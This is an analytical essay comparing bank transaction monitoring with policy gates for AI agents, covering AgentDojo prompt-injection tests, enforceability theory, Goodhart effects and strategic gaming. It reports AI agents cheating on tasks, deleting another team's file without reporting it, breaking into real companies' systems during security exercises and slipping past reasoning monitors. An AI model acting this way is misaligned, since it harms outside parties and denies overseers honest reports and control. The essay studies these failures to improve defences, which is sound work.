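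Missing rules are harder to notice than faulty ones. NOMOS drew draft rules from only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy. Of the 40 retail violations that got past the gate, 21 involved two requirements that NOMOS had not turned into rules. The software gave no error, as with the missing transaction code at Commonwealth Bank.

### When gates helped an airline agent

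Yu and colleagues tested their gate on the same simulated airline that Reddy and colleagues used. They ran each of its 50 customer-service tasks five times, with a small open model as the agent. For comparison, they built a verifier in which a language model reads the whole conversation before each change to a booking.

| Check on the agent | Average success | Success in all five trials | Model calls by the check, in 250 runs |
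|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2% | 20.0% | 0 |
| NOMOS gate | 47.6% | 32.0% | 0 |
| Model-based verifier | 47.2% | 38.0% | 347 |

The gate and the verifier did not differ significantly in success, but runs with the verifier were 74% longer than runs with the gate, which took about three microseconds per decision. The verifier also depended on a strong model. With a smaller local one, it succeeded in all five trials on only 16% of tasks. Compared with no check, the gate's gain in average success could be due to chance, but its gains in completing the same task two, three or four times in a row were significant.

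Without the gate, 234 of the agent's 353 changes to bookings broke the airline's policy, according to a separate set of hand-written rules, compared with 3 of 116 with the gate. The gate refused 226 attempts, so the agent made far fewer changes, but it completed more tasks because a forbidden change usually makes the final booking wrong. The 66% violation rate without the gate depends partly on how one reads the policy. It falls to 37% if a customer's single "yes" can cover several announced changes, but the improvement is still large.

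Reddy and colleagues' hand-written gates raised gpt-4o-mini's average success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with 15 new trials per task gave almost the same gain. Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate refused an action, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. The small rise on the other 24 tasks could be due to chance.

One gate, which checks whether a booking qualifies for cancellation, accounted for nearly all of the improvement. It refused 161 calls, all correctly. In one task, the customer lies to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gate handled this correctly in all 16 trials, and agents without it in at most one of 16. The gate looked up the booking itself, so the lie did not affect its decision.

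A gate for baggage charges did much worse, with only 2 of its 42 refusals correct. Even when a refusal was correct, the agent did not always go on to complete the task. In one case it kept attempting actions that the same gate refused, instead of finding a permitted alternative, and failed all five trials.

Gates did not improve the success rate at the simulated retailer, whose tools already reject most forbidden changes. The rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, which could be chance, though a bug in one gate also blocked some corrected calls. Stronger models may need gates less, but gpt-5.2, which is no longer current, still attempted forbidden changes at the airline. Gates raised its success rate there from 61.2% to 71.6% in one small test.

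### Tests with planted instructions

The airline's customers sometimes lied, but nobody tried to take over the agent. Yu and colleagues tested that threat with AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in the documents and messages an agent reads. Its banking part pairs each of 16 user tasks with each of 9 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account, for a total of 144 pairs. They ran the standard attack twice and an "adaptive" attack once. In the adaptive attack, the planted text claimed that the account holder had approved the payment and that the payee was already known.

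| Pairs of task and attack | Standard, no gate | Standard, gate | Adaptive, no gate | Adaptive, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 288 | 288 | 144 | 144 |
| Agent attempted the attacker's call | 142 | 122 | 55 | 61 |
| Gate refused it | | 122 | | 61 |
| Attack succeeded | 134 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

A pair counted as attempted if the agent made at least one call containing the attacker's account number or the password the attacker chose. The gate refused these calls in all 183 attempted pairs. In the other 249 pairs with a gate, the agent never made such a call, so those pairs don't show whether the gate works.

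Three rules were enough to cover nine attacker goals because most of the goals depend on who receives the money. The main rule lets the agent pay only recipients whom the user has named or who appear in the account's payment history. The wording of the planted text doesn't affect this rule.

But the rule does not check whether the user asked for the payment. In 8 of the 288 standard pairs and 7 of the 144 adaptive ones, the planted text led the agent to send money to someone the user had paid before. These payments totaled $1,320. With a different model, Llama-3.3-70B, this happened in 11 of 140 pairs, and the payments totaled $41,250. Most of that came from one task in which the user had only asked a question and the agent sent four payments of $10,000 each. The benchmark counted none of these as successful attacks because the money did not reach the attacker.

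The adaptive attack was also a limited test of adaptation. Yu and colleagues wrote its text knowing the rules, but nobody revised it after seeing what the gate refused. They also wrote the bank's policy, since the benchmark has none. They did not test an attacker who first sends the victim a small payment to appear in the payment history as a known contact.

### What a monitor can enforce

Better rules could fix some of these gaps, but every gate has a basic limit. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies monitors that check a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a policy. Such a monitor can base its decisions only on the steps so far, not on what the program would do later or would have done in other circumstances.

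Let *σ* be a complete run of the program and *σ*[1..*i*] its first *i* steps. A monitor can enforce a policy only if every violation has a point of no return:

if *σ* breaks the policy, there is some *i* such that every run beginning with *σ*[1..*i*] also breaks it

Computer scientists call a policy with this feature a safety property. One of Schneider's example policies forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to record whether a read has happened. After a read, any attempt to send is a violation, whatever comes next. The shop's limit rule is also a safety property, because a refund that takes the total above the purchase price breaks it at once.

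A requirement that the agent eventually pay every valid refund is not a safety property, because the agent could always still pay tomorrow, so the requirement is never definitely broken. With a 14-day deadline, it is definitely broken if the deadline passes without payment. A gate still can't enforce the deadline, since it can refuse calls but can't stop time from passing. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), which applies this theory to AI agents, cites later work that separates actions a monitor can control from those it can only observe. Basin et al. (2012) also describe more powerful monitors that can insert or suppress actions as well as stop the program.

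Policy gates also cannot enforce policies that compare different runs. Suppose the shop's agent must not treat customers differently because of their nationality. A gate cannot tell from one refused refund whether the agent did so, because that depends on what the agent would have decided for a customer of another nationality. Schneider makes the same point about secrecy. Whether a message leaks a secret depends partly on whether a different secret would have changed the message. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) applies this to AI agents and concludes that their guardrails cannot enforce purposes that depend on such comparisons.

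A policy gate cannot distinguish an honest customer's intent from a fraudster's if both lead the agent to make the same call in the same state, because the gate's inputs are the same and it must return the same decision. It could apply a test of purpose, like the one in the US ban on structuring, only if some recorded fact differed between the two.

Even for policies a gate can enforce, the guarantee covers only calls that reach it. *guardscope* (2026) lists 15 paths by which a model's decision can lead to an effect, and stresses that a control can evaluate only actions that pass through it. If the shop's agent can also run commands on the server that holds the payment records, it may be able to bypass the refund rules. A gate can also fail. Reddy and colleagues set theirs to let a call through if the gate's code crashed, which avoids needless refusals but removes the guarantee for that call.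 Jin and colleagues' system refuses calls that are malformed or name an unknown tool, but they explicitly claim no formal safety guarantee for it.

### The price of stricter rules

When a gate can't enforce the policy people want, engineers can use a stricter one that it can enforce. A ban on sending messages after reading a file prevents leaks from the file, but it also blocks every harmless message sent later. Schneider notes that in the extreme case, a policy that permits no runs satisfies any other policy of this kind.

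When several gates run together, the agent has to satisfy all of them. Adding a gate never permits something that another forbids, so it is easy to build up protection in pieces, but the refusals also accumulate. Two rules can even block each other permanently if each forbids the tool that would satisfy the other. The checks in NOMOS don't test for this because they examine each rule separately.

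Yu and colleagues measured the downside in AgentDojo's four settings. Their rules mostly limited the agent to acting on people, accounts and files the user had named, with an exception in banking for the payment history.

| Setting | Attacks that succeeded, without and with the gate | Tasks completed without an attack, without and with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5%, 0% | 79.2%, 70.8% |
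| Travel booking | 10.0%, 3.6% | 75.0%, 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3%, 0% | 87.5%, 65.0% |
| Team messaging | 70.5%, 0% | 90.5%, 14.3% |

Task completion fell most in team messaging, where people often ask an agent to act on something it must first find by reading. If a user asks it to summarise an article that a colleague posted, the request doesn't include the article's address. The gate can't distinguish that address from one planted by an attacker, so it refuses both. In banking and travel, where users usually name the payee or the hotel, the drops were small enough to be due to chance. Some lost tasks were not false refusals. In 48 banking runs without an attack, the gate refused only three calls, and one of those was a refund that the agent had misdirected.

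Some false refusals come from a misread policy. The airline forbids changes to basic economy flights but lets passengers upgrade the cabin on them. The NOMOS rule blocked both. Yu and colleagues could not find the mistake by comparing the rule's decisions with those of their hand-written rules, which contained the same mistake. They found it by having another language model review the refusals and then checking its objections against the booking data. Banks that validate a new rule against an old one could easily miss an error that both rules share.

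### Adding a model's judgement

A language model can read context that fixed conditions miss, so some designs use one for part of the decision. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to answer narrow questions with a fixed set of answers, such as whether an account number came from the user or from an untrusted document. Fixed rules then make the decision from those answers. Before deployment, a program checks every combination of answers to make sure the rules never violate a list of security requirements.

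With DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent, this reduced the attack success rate in AgentDojo from 6.1% to zero, while the share of tasks completed when no attack was present fell from 87.8% to 75.5%. In AgentDyn, a newer benchmark where agents must find more of their targets by reading, successful attacks fell from 8.6% to 0.7% and completed tasks from 76.7% to 60.0%. But the rules worked poorly on unfamiliar tasks. When Zhang and colleagues applied the rules they had developed on AgentDojo to AgentDyn, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 10% of its tasks. The formal check covers only the rules, not the model's answers that they depend on. If the model wrongly answers that an attacker's account number came from the user, the gate will apply the rules to that false answer.

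*Think Before You Act* divides the work differently. Code checks facts such as dates and amounts, and a small model judges what depends on the conversation, such as whether the customer agreed to the change. On the 50 airline tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the agent and one trial per task, the results were:

- 50.0% success with no check;
- 57.1% with the model's judgement alone;
- 68.0% with the code alone;
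- 72.0% with both.

The last step, from 68% to 72%, is a difference of two tasks, so the code probably accounted for most of the improvement. Sending every change back once without checking it did not improve on the 50% score, which suggests that GPT-4.1 benefited from the checks, not just from a second chance. With another agent model, gpt-oss-120b, a second chance alone helped as much as the full system.

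This design improves the agent's work but does not guarantee that the agent follows the policy. After the check has sent a change back twice, the system carries out the agent's next proposal without checking it. A strict gate would keep refusing, at the risk of leaving the agent stuck. The agent also made errors that the policy permitted. Of 101 incorrect calls in development data, 42 failed none of the questions derived from the policy but were not what the user had asked for.

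### Approvals that people don't read

A gate can leave doubtful calls to a person, as the shop's approval rule does, but this works only if the person reads them. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who receive many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

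Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed, so they evidently examined some kinds of request more closely. Many also avoided requests altogether. Among active users of the command-line version, 5% had allowed every shell command to run without asking, and another 43% had allowed programs such as Python that can do almost anything a shell command can.

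A controlled test gives more direct evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do programming work, and once in each session it replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had nothing of their own at stake in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than people at their jobs, but the decline within sessions is consistent with fatigue.

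The same test supports the case for model-based checking. Anthropic's classifier, a model that reviews each action in context, blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed, so requiring both approvals would have reduced the misses only to 110. These are Anthropic's own figures for a product it sells, and the test used clearly dangerous commands, which are easier to recognise than subtle ones. In tests against attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, the classifier missed 12% at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

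A classifier can catch mistakes that are hard to anticipate in a rule. At Anthropic, someone asked an AI agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. A fixed rule could ban that role, but it would also block people who need it, whereas the classifier compared the role with the request.

Anthropic uses both methods in Claude Code. Users' permission rules run before the classifier. Claude Code sets aside very broad permissions, which would let commands skip the classifier. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

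## What happens when an optimiser works against fixed rules?

An optimiser is any person, program or training process that keeps adjusting what it does to get more of something. When it works against a fixed rule, it tends to end up at the edge of what the rule permits. A direct limit still bounds the harm at that edge, but a proxy rule may not, because the optimiser can remove the sign that the rule reacts to and still do the harm.

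### Limits per action and limits on totals

Suppose the gain from an action rises with its amount, and a rule forbids amounts above *T*. The best permitted amount is then *T*, or just under it if the rule also forbids *T*. This is why structured deposits gather just below $10,000. The argument assumes that the optimiser knows *T* and has no other reason to prefer a smaller amount.

The optimiser can also act more than once. If each action gains *g*(*T*) and costs *k* in effort or risk, then *n* actions gain

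*n* × (*g*(*T*) − *k*)

This total grows without limit as long as *g*(*T*) is larger than *k*. *k* is substantial for a launderer, who has to visit a bank or pay a helper to make another deposit, but close to zero for an AI agent making another tool call.

A shop might let its agent pay refunds of up to $500 each. The agent could still pay out $20,000 in forty refunds of $500. A daily limit of $2,000 on total refunds would stop it after four.

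| Rule | Most it can pay in a day with 40 refunds | With 400 refunds |
|---|---|---|
| At most $500 per refund | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| At most $50 per refund | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| At most $2,000 per day in total | $2,000 | $2,000 |

An optimiser can get around a tenfold cut in the limit per refund by making ten times as many refunds. But a gate can enforce a limit on the daily total, which is a safety property in Schneider's sense.

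The daily total keeps losses bounded only if the agents share one total and someone reviews the payments before too many days pass. At $2,000 a day, one agent can pay out $60,000 in 30 days, and ten agents with separate totals can pay out $600,000. If the total doesn't count discount codes, an agent that can issue them also has another way to give money away.

A total limit can also hurt honest customers. If a fraudster takes $2,000 in the morning, the gate will block every honest refund until the next day, unless an employee reviews the refunds above the limit.

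In a simulation in Xufeng He's *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026), firms that could learn moved closer to the legal threshold under precise rules that a computer can apply than under ambiguous ones. A measure of how much conduct lay near the threshold was 0.411 under the precise rules and 0.367 under the ambiguous ones. Regular updates to the rules slightly reduced harm to consumers but did not reliably stop firms from searching for the boundary. A design meant to discourage gaming lowered the measure by 0.032 and cost no more to run. These effects are modest and depend on how the simulation's firms learn.

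### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation can break the link between a goal and its proxy.

Suppose the shop refunds customers without approval if their accounts are more than a year old, because fraud on old accounts has been rare. Account age is a proxy for honesty, and it can fail in all four ways.

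| Variant | What it assumes | How the account rule fails |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy equals the goal plus random error | Some old accounts belong to dishonest customers, so the oldest are less trustworthy than their age suggests |
| Extremal | The link holds in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones | Many ten-year-old accounts without recent purchases are abandoned ones that thieves have taken over |
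| Causal | The rule-maker's own action changes the proxy without changing the goal | The shop buys a rival and gives all the rival's customers the same early joining date |
| Adversarial | Someone else has different goals and responds to the rule | Fraudsters open accounts and wait a year |

Regressional error is unavoidable with an imperfect measure. If honesty and the error in the score vary by the same amount, a customer who scores 4 points above average is probably only about 2 points above average in honesty. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. It describes regressional error as the easiest variant to deal with, since statistics can correct for it. It describes the extremal variant as harder to anticipate, because the system can behave well in ordinary conditions and then change sharply with little or no warning.

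In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that the effect of optimising a measure also depends on the tail of the gap between the measure and the goal, meaning how often very large gaps occur. Long tails favour Goodhart's law, which they divide into a weak form, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, and a strong form, in which it does harm.

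Rare errors in a rule matter more against an optimiser because it searches for them. Suppose one in 1,000 of the actions a rule permits is harmful, and the harmful ones score highest on the agent's objective. An agent that picks permitted actions at random does harm about once in 1,000 actions, and a test on ordinary behaviour would put the rule's error rate at the same 0.1%. An agent that compares 1,000 permitted actions and picks the highest-scoring one has a 63% chance of choosing a harmful one. If it compares 5,000, the chance is over 99%.

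A direct limit leaves no such gap for the harm it counts. The shop wants to limit the money it pays out in refunds, and the $2,000 limit applies to exactly that, so an optimiser can reach $2,000 but not exceed it. The gap returns if the shop cares about all its losses and the limit counts only refunds.

### When it costs something to pass

How much a given proxy will weaken, which Goodhart's law doesn't specify, depends largely on how hard the proxy is to fake. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) shows this with a two-player game. The paper starts from the finding that children from homes with many books do better at school. If a school admitted pupils by the number of books at home, parents could buy books and leave them unread in the attic.

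In the game, a "Jury" publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people. A "Contestant" sees the rule and may change their features, at a cost known to both players. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so the Contestant will turn a rejection into an acceptance whenever the change costs less than 2. The Jury scores well if its decisions are right for the Contestant's original features.

For one broad class of costs, the Jury's best reply is to raise the threshold by as much as a Contestant would find it worthwhile to climb. Suppose the shop's honest customers have each made at least ten purchases and fraudsters at most four. An extra purchase made only to pass costs $10, and passing is worth $100.

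- With a threshold of 10, a fraudster with four purchases makes six more for $60 and passes.
- With a threshold of 14, the same fraudster needs ten more for $100, which leaves no profit. An honest customer with ten purchases can make four more for $40 and still comes out ahead.

The higher threshold separates the two groups perfectly, but honest customers near the line have to buy things they didn't want. The Jury's score doesn't include that expense.

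The result also assumes that passing is worth the same to everyone. If it is worth $1,000 to a fraudster, the threshold has to rise to 104 purchases. An honest customer with ten purchases would have to spend $940 to gain $100, and would give up. A proxy that separates people well at low stakes can therefore fail when the stakes rise for only one group.

The model also explains why direct limits hold. A fraudster can get under a limit on the total only by taking less money. Hardt and colleagues make a similar point about spam. A spammer loses almost nothing by changing a message's length, but a message meant to spread malicious software is worth much less without its link to that software.

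The researchers tested the idea on 7,076 short reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. A classifier designed with the spammers' costs in mind was more accurate than a standard one, even with a small amount of gaming and when the researchers' estimates of the costs were wrong. The researchers calculated how a spammer would best respond, rather than observing real spammers.

For costs in general, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it quickly for every set of costs. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under another standard assumption about hard problems, it is also hard to find a rule that is merely better than all its close neighbours. These results concern the worst case, so a shop may still be able to write a good rule for its own customers.

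As with banks' secret thresholds, outsiders can learn about a hidden rule from its decisions. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) builds this into a model of a launderer who watches which accounts the authorities freeze. The launderer's estimate of the secret threshold is

estimated threshold = lowest suspicion score among the frozen accounts

The launderer then splits payments, changes their timing or route, or opens new accounts, and is worse off the further these changes depart from the preferred plan. The estimate requires good information about how suspicious each account looked, which a real launderer may lack. An AI agent gets much clearer information if each forbidden call is refused immediately.

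### Learning programs against financial detectors

In the models above, the optimiser already knows the best response or can work it out. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a program could learn a response from scratch. The program tried to get fraudulent card payments past a detector, and its only feedback after each attempt was whether the payment had gone through.

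A payment had to pass both parts of the detector. One was a fixed rule that rejected any payment with a feature among the most extreme 10% of values in past data. The other was a machine-learning model, either a random forest, which combines many decision trees, or a neural network. The table gives the share of fraudulent payments that succeeded, averaged over all attempts up to that point.

| Data and what the program controlled | Model | Frauds the model caught in an ordinary test | Success over 300 attempts | 1,000 | 4,000 |
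|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented payments, all features | Random forest | 82% | 15% | 37% | 75% |
| Invented payments, all features | Neural network | 81% | 72% | 86% | 89% |
| Invented payments, but not the card's or terminal's history | Random forest | 82% | 24% | 25% | 28% |
| Invented payments, but not the card's or terminal's history | Neural network | 81% | 80% | 93% | 97% |
| Real payments from 2013, a quarter of the features | Random forest | 91% | 46% | 57% | 64% |
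| Real payments from 2013, a quarter of the features | Neural network | 90% | 88% | 94% | 96% |

On invented payments, the random forest and the neural network caught almost the same share of fraud in an ordinary test. But when the program couldn't control the history, 28% of its payments got past the random forest and 97% got past the neural network.

The random forest's good result fits the theory about features that are hard to fake. A thief can choose the amount of a payment but can't easily change what the card's owner bought last month, and this detector evidently relied on that history. It had already missed 18% of fraud in the ordinary test, so the attacking program gained fairly little from thousands of attempts. The neural network had the same history and was still easy to evade, so including a feature that is hard to fake doesn't help unless the decision depends on it.

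A real thief would struggle to make 4,000 attempts, because each failure may mean losing a card. The detectors also stayed the same throughout, whereas a bank would update its own. Both parts of the detector ran together, so we can't tell how much the fixed rule contributed. For the real payments, the researchers had to pick at random which features the program controlled, because the published data don't include what the features mean.

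Launderers can reduce a detector's accuracy with much less freedom. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026), a simulated launderer could only redirect illicit transfers among accounts the launderer already controlled, without adding accounts or changing amounts. Well-chosen changes cut a standard measure of the detector's accuracy by up to a fifth, while random changes reduced it much less. Training the detector on such attacks restored much of its resistance and changed its accuracy on ordinary data by at most 1.3 percentage points.

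Training a detector against adapting opponents can help even if the detector then stays fixed, as a rule set does between revisions. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (2026) reports a test outside finance, on coordinated campaigns to spread messages online. The researchers froze four detectors and trained new evading programs against each. In the worst case, a detector trained once on fixed examples missed 81% of the new programs, while one trained against a range of adapting opponents missed 23%. But the new programs had only 100 rounds of training, and more of them might have escaped detection with longer training.

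### How often AI agents cheat

The only purpose of the programs in these experiments was to get past the detector. Most AI agents are given ordinary tasks, so it matters whether they look for forbidden shortcuts without being asked.

AI agents differ widely in how often they cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The security company Gray Swan measures this with its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. Among the 20 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

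The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

A gate would have allowed the deletion if its rule only confined the agent to the shared storage area, but would have blocked it if the rule checked whether another team was using the file. Gray Swan's figures measure how often agents take such shortcuts, not how often a gate would catch them or whether the agents would then look for a way around it.

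The averages can also hide cheating concentrated in a few scenarios. An agent that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%. Its rate in real use could be far higher or zero, depending on how often it met that situation. Even a 0.8% rate would mean eight cases in every 1,000 runs if real tasks were as tempting as the test. Counts of cheating may also be too low. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, treats its own counts as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases.

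Telling an agent not to cheat helps but may push it towards other shortcuts. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 security exercises under three sets of instructions. With the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing the systems that ran the test. Nothing enforced these instructions, so the study doesn't measure how well gates work, but a gate that blocked only web searches might well produce the same shift.

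### Security tests connected to the internet

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real companies' systems. The models were doing security exercises that required them to find hidden information on a target machine. They were told they had no internet access, but they did have it because an outside partner had set up the exercises incorrectly. Each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

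In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository for Python packages, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used credentials that one of those systems leaked to get into a security company's database. It repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated despite considerable evidence that they were real. When Anthropic reran parts of the exercise with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

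Anthropic describes the behaviour as reckless pursuit of the task, helped by biased reasoning. It found no attempt at concealment and no goals beyond the exercise. In a later simulation of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% may overstate what they would do in reality.

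Nothing enforced the statement that the models had no internet access, so they did not defeat a policy gate. The incidents therefore show how persistently a model can pursue a task, but not how well a gate would stop it. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated from the internet as intended. Isolation limits a model directly, because a model without a connection cannot reach an outside company, whatever it believes about its surroundings.

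A check that takes the model's reasoning into account is easier to mislead than a fixed rule. Anthropic tested new monitors that review a model's written reasoning afterwards. They missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A fixed network block would not have used that reasoning. Other AI-based checks did better. Anthropic's live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and the classifier in Claude Code would have blocked two of the three main incidents.

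But an isolated environment limits the harm only if the software around it has no flaw that the model can find. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for the answers to a security test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

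Some tasks also need the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate British government test in which Mythos 5 was deliberately given access and took unauthorised actions online. Anyone who gives a model internet access has to decide which sites and actions to allow, and those rules will be harder to get right than a complete block.

### Attackers, tasks and training

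Pressure on a gate can come from an outside attacker, a model pursuing its task, or training that rewards whatever passes. These sources differ mainly in how many attempts they get and what happens to the lessons from those attempts.

An outside attacker intends the harm and can spend weeks planning how to get around the rule. Attackers also share what they learn. The adaptive attack on NOMOS tested only one round of this process. The card-fraud program, which had up to 4,000 rounds, is a better guide to a patient attacker who can tolerate failed attempts.

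For a model pursuing its task, any harm is a side effect rather than the goal, so when a rule blocks one action, the model may switch to a permitted way of doing the work. It usually gets only a few attempts before the session ends. But if no permitted way exists, as in some of the exercises that Anthropic examined, a capable model may spend hours looking for another way. The model also starts inside the system, with tools and access that an outsider would first have to steal.

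Training differs from both because no one has to look for a way past the gate. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and the training process makes rewarded behaviour more likely. If training rewards completed tasks while a gate is in place, actions the gate refuses earn nothing, and any action that passes the gate and completes the task earns the reward, even if it is harmful.

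Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of failure a cobra effect, after a story from colonial India. The British authorities supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people began breeding cobras to collect it. In such cases the rule-maker creates the pressure on the proxy, here the number of dead cobras, by rewarding people for it.

This pressure is hard to match because training makes so many attempts. Suppose a harmful way past a proxy rule turns up by chance once in 100,000 attempts. An attacker who makes 100 random attempts has about a 0.1% chance of finding it. A training run with 10 million attempts will find it about 100 times by chance alone, and each reward makes the model more likely to use it again. The finished model may then use it routinely, without any sign in its reasoning that it is avoiding a rule.

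What the model learns depends on the kind of rule. The shop's rule limits the total to $2,000, so the model can learn only to work within that limit. The airline's rule on unread records is a proxy, which the model can learn to satisfy by opening each record and ignoring its contents.

There is limited evidence on how far such lessons spread. InternetUA's report mentions an August 2026 Anthropic study in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. However, when Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, it found examples of such reasoning but no increase during training, which suggests that the training environments did not directly reward it. Anthropic could not identify a single cause, and has renewed efforts to fix or remove environments that reward bad behaviour.

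## Which lessons from banking carry over to AI gates, and which do not?

Banks' monitoring rules have weaknesses that an AI gate can largely avoid. The money has usually moved by the time anyone looks, each bank sees only its own customers, and nobody knows how much laundering the rules miss. But AI agents make other problems with rule-based monitoring worse, because they act faster than launderers, use more versatile tools and sometimes help to write the rules.

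### Where a gate has the advantage

A gate refuses a refund before any money is sent, so late detection matters much less than in banking. False alarms matter more, because each one stops legitimate work. A gate whose refusals were wrong 94% of the time, like the alerts in the earlier example, would block about 16 legitimate calls for each harmful one. Many of the proxy rules that banks use to create alerts would therefore be unusable for blocking calls.

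An operator can also log every call its agent makes to every tool, so it can enforce a daily total without help from anyone else. Ratzlaf bought his cheques from eight banks, and none of them could add up the total. The banking finding that people can defeat a limit by spreading transactions across banks therefore applies less to agents.

The shop has to count all its agents together, including any helpers an agent starts. Even then, an outside attacker can try the same trick on fifty shops, each of which sees only one attempt.

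AI gates are also easier to test. A bank can replay old payments through a new rule, but it can't find out how past launderers would have responded to it. A developer can restore a copy of the shop's systems, give the agent the same task again and watch what it does under the new rule. If a lower refund limit leads the agent to split refunds, the developer may find out before the rule goes live. The final state of the records often shows whether the agent did the right thing, as in the airline tests, whereas a bank can compare a rule's results only with its own past suspicions.

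This makes the most discouraging finding from banking, that nobody can measure what the rules miss, less applicable to AI gates. The problem remains, because a test covers only the tasks someone thought to include. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a simulation, as some of Anthropic's models apparently did when the company reran its security incidents.

The operator of an AI gate may also have better incentives than a bank. A shop that pays out false refunds loses its own money, while a bank that overlooks laundering loses little unless a regulator finds out. The neglect behind most of the large bank penalties should therefore be less common where the operator bears the loss. The operator's position is closer to a bank's when the harm falls on outsiders, as it did when Claude models broke into other companies' systems.

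### Where agents are harder to control than launderers

An agent that makes one call every two seconds makes 43,200 a day, and extra calls are almost no burden to it. The banking evidence on structuring comes from people for whom each extra deposit is a burden, so it probably understates the problem for any limit on single actions.

Speed also undermines secret thresholds. Suppose the shop hides its approval limit, but the agent can tell when a refund is sent to a person for approval. By halving the range each time, the agent could find any limit up to $1,000, to the nearest dollar, in about ten attempts. A launderer would need about ten deposits and wouldn't be told directly whether any of them had triggered an alert. Spar Nord's customers showed no sign of knowing the bank's secret thresholds, but that is little evidence that a gate's limit would stay secret from an agent. An operator can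 make probing harder by suspending an agent after a few refusals, though this also stops agents that have made honest mistakes.

An AI gate may also have to check a wider range of actions than a bank's monitoring rules do. A cash deposit has an amount, a date, an account and a few other fields, all of which a rule can test, but a tool that runs code accepts any program. A gate might refuse the command that deletes a file, but a program can also overwrite the file with nothing or move it to a folder that the computer empties every night. Computer scientists proved in the 1950s that no general method can tell from a program's text whether it will have a given effect.

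This strengthens the lesson from TD Bank, whose rules left most of its payments uncovered. Banks respond to a new laundering method by adding a scenario, but an operator can't write a rule for every program. Limiting what any program can reach works better, for instance by running it on a copy of the files, without a network connection or the password to the payment service. These limits hold however the program is written, as long as the software that enforces them has no flaw.

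The case for independent checks is stronger for AI gates than for banks, because a language model may well draft the rules for an agent. Launderers do not write the rules that banks apply to them, although corrupt employees sometimes leak thresholds. A model can get a rule wrong simply by misreading the policy, as happened with the drafted telecom rule that banned payment requests for overdue bills. If one model drafts a rule, writes its tests and then works under it, the same misreading can survive all three stages. Training could also favour looser rules if it rewarded the model for completing tasks while letting it edit the gate.

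### Banking practices worth copying

Reviewing a sample of what the rules allowed is the most direct way to find what they miss. US Bancorp tested transactions just below its alert thresholds and found suspicious activity that its rules had missed, but the bank later stopped the tests.

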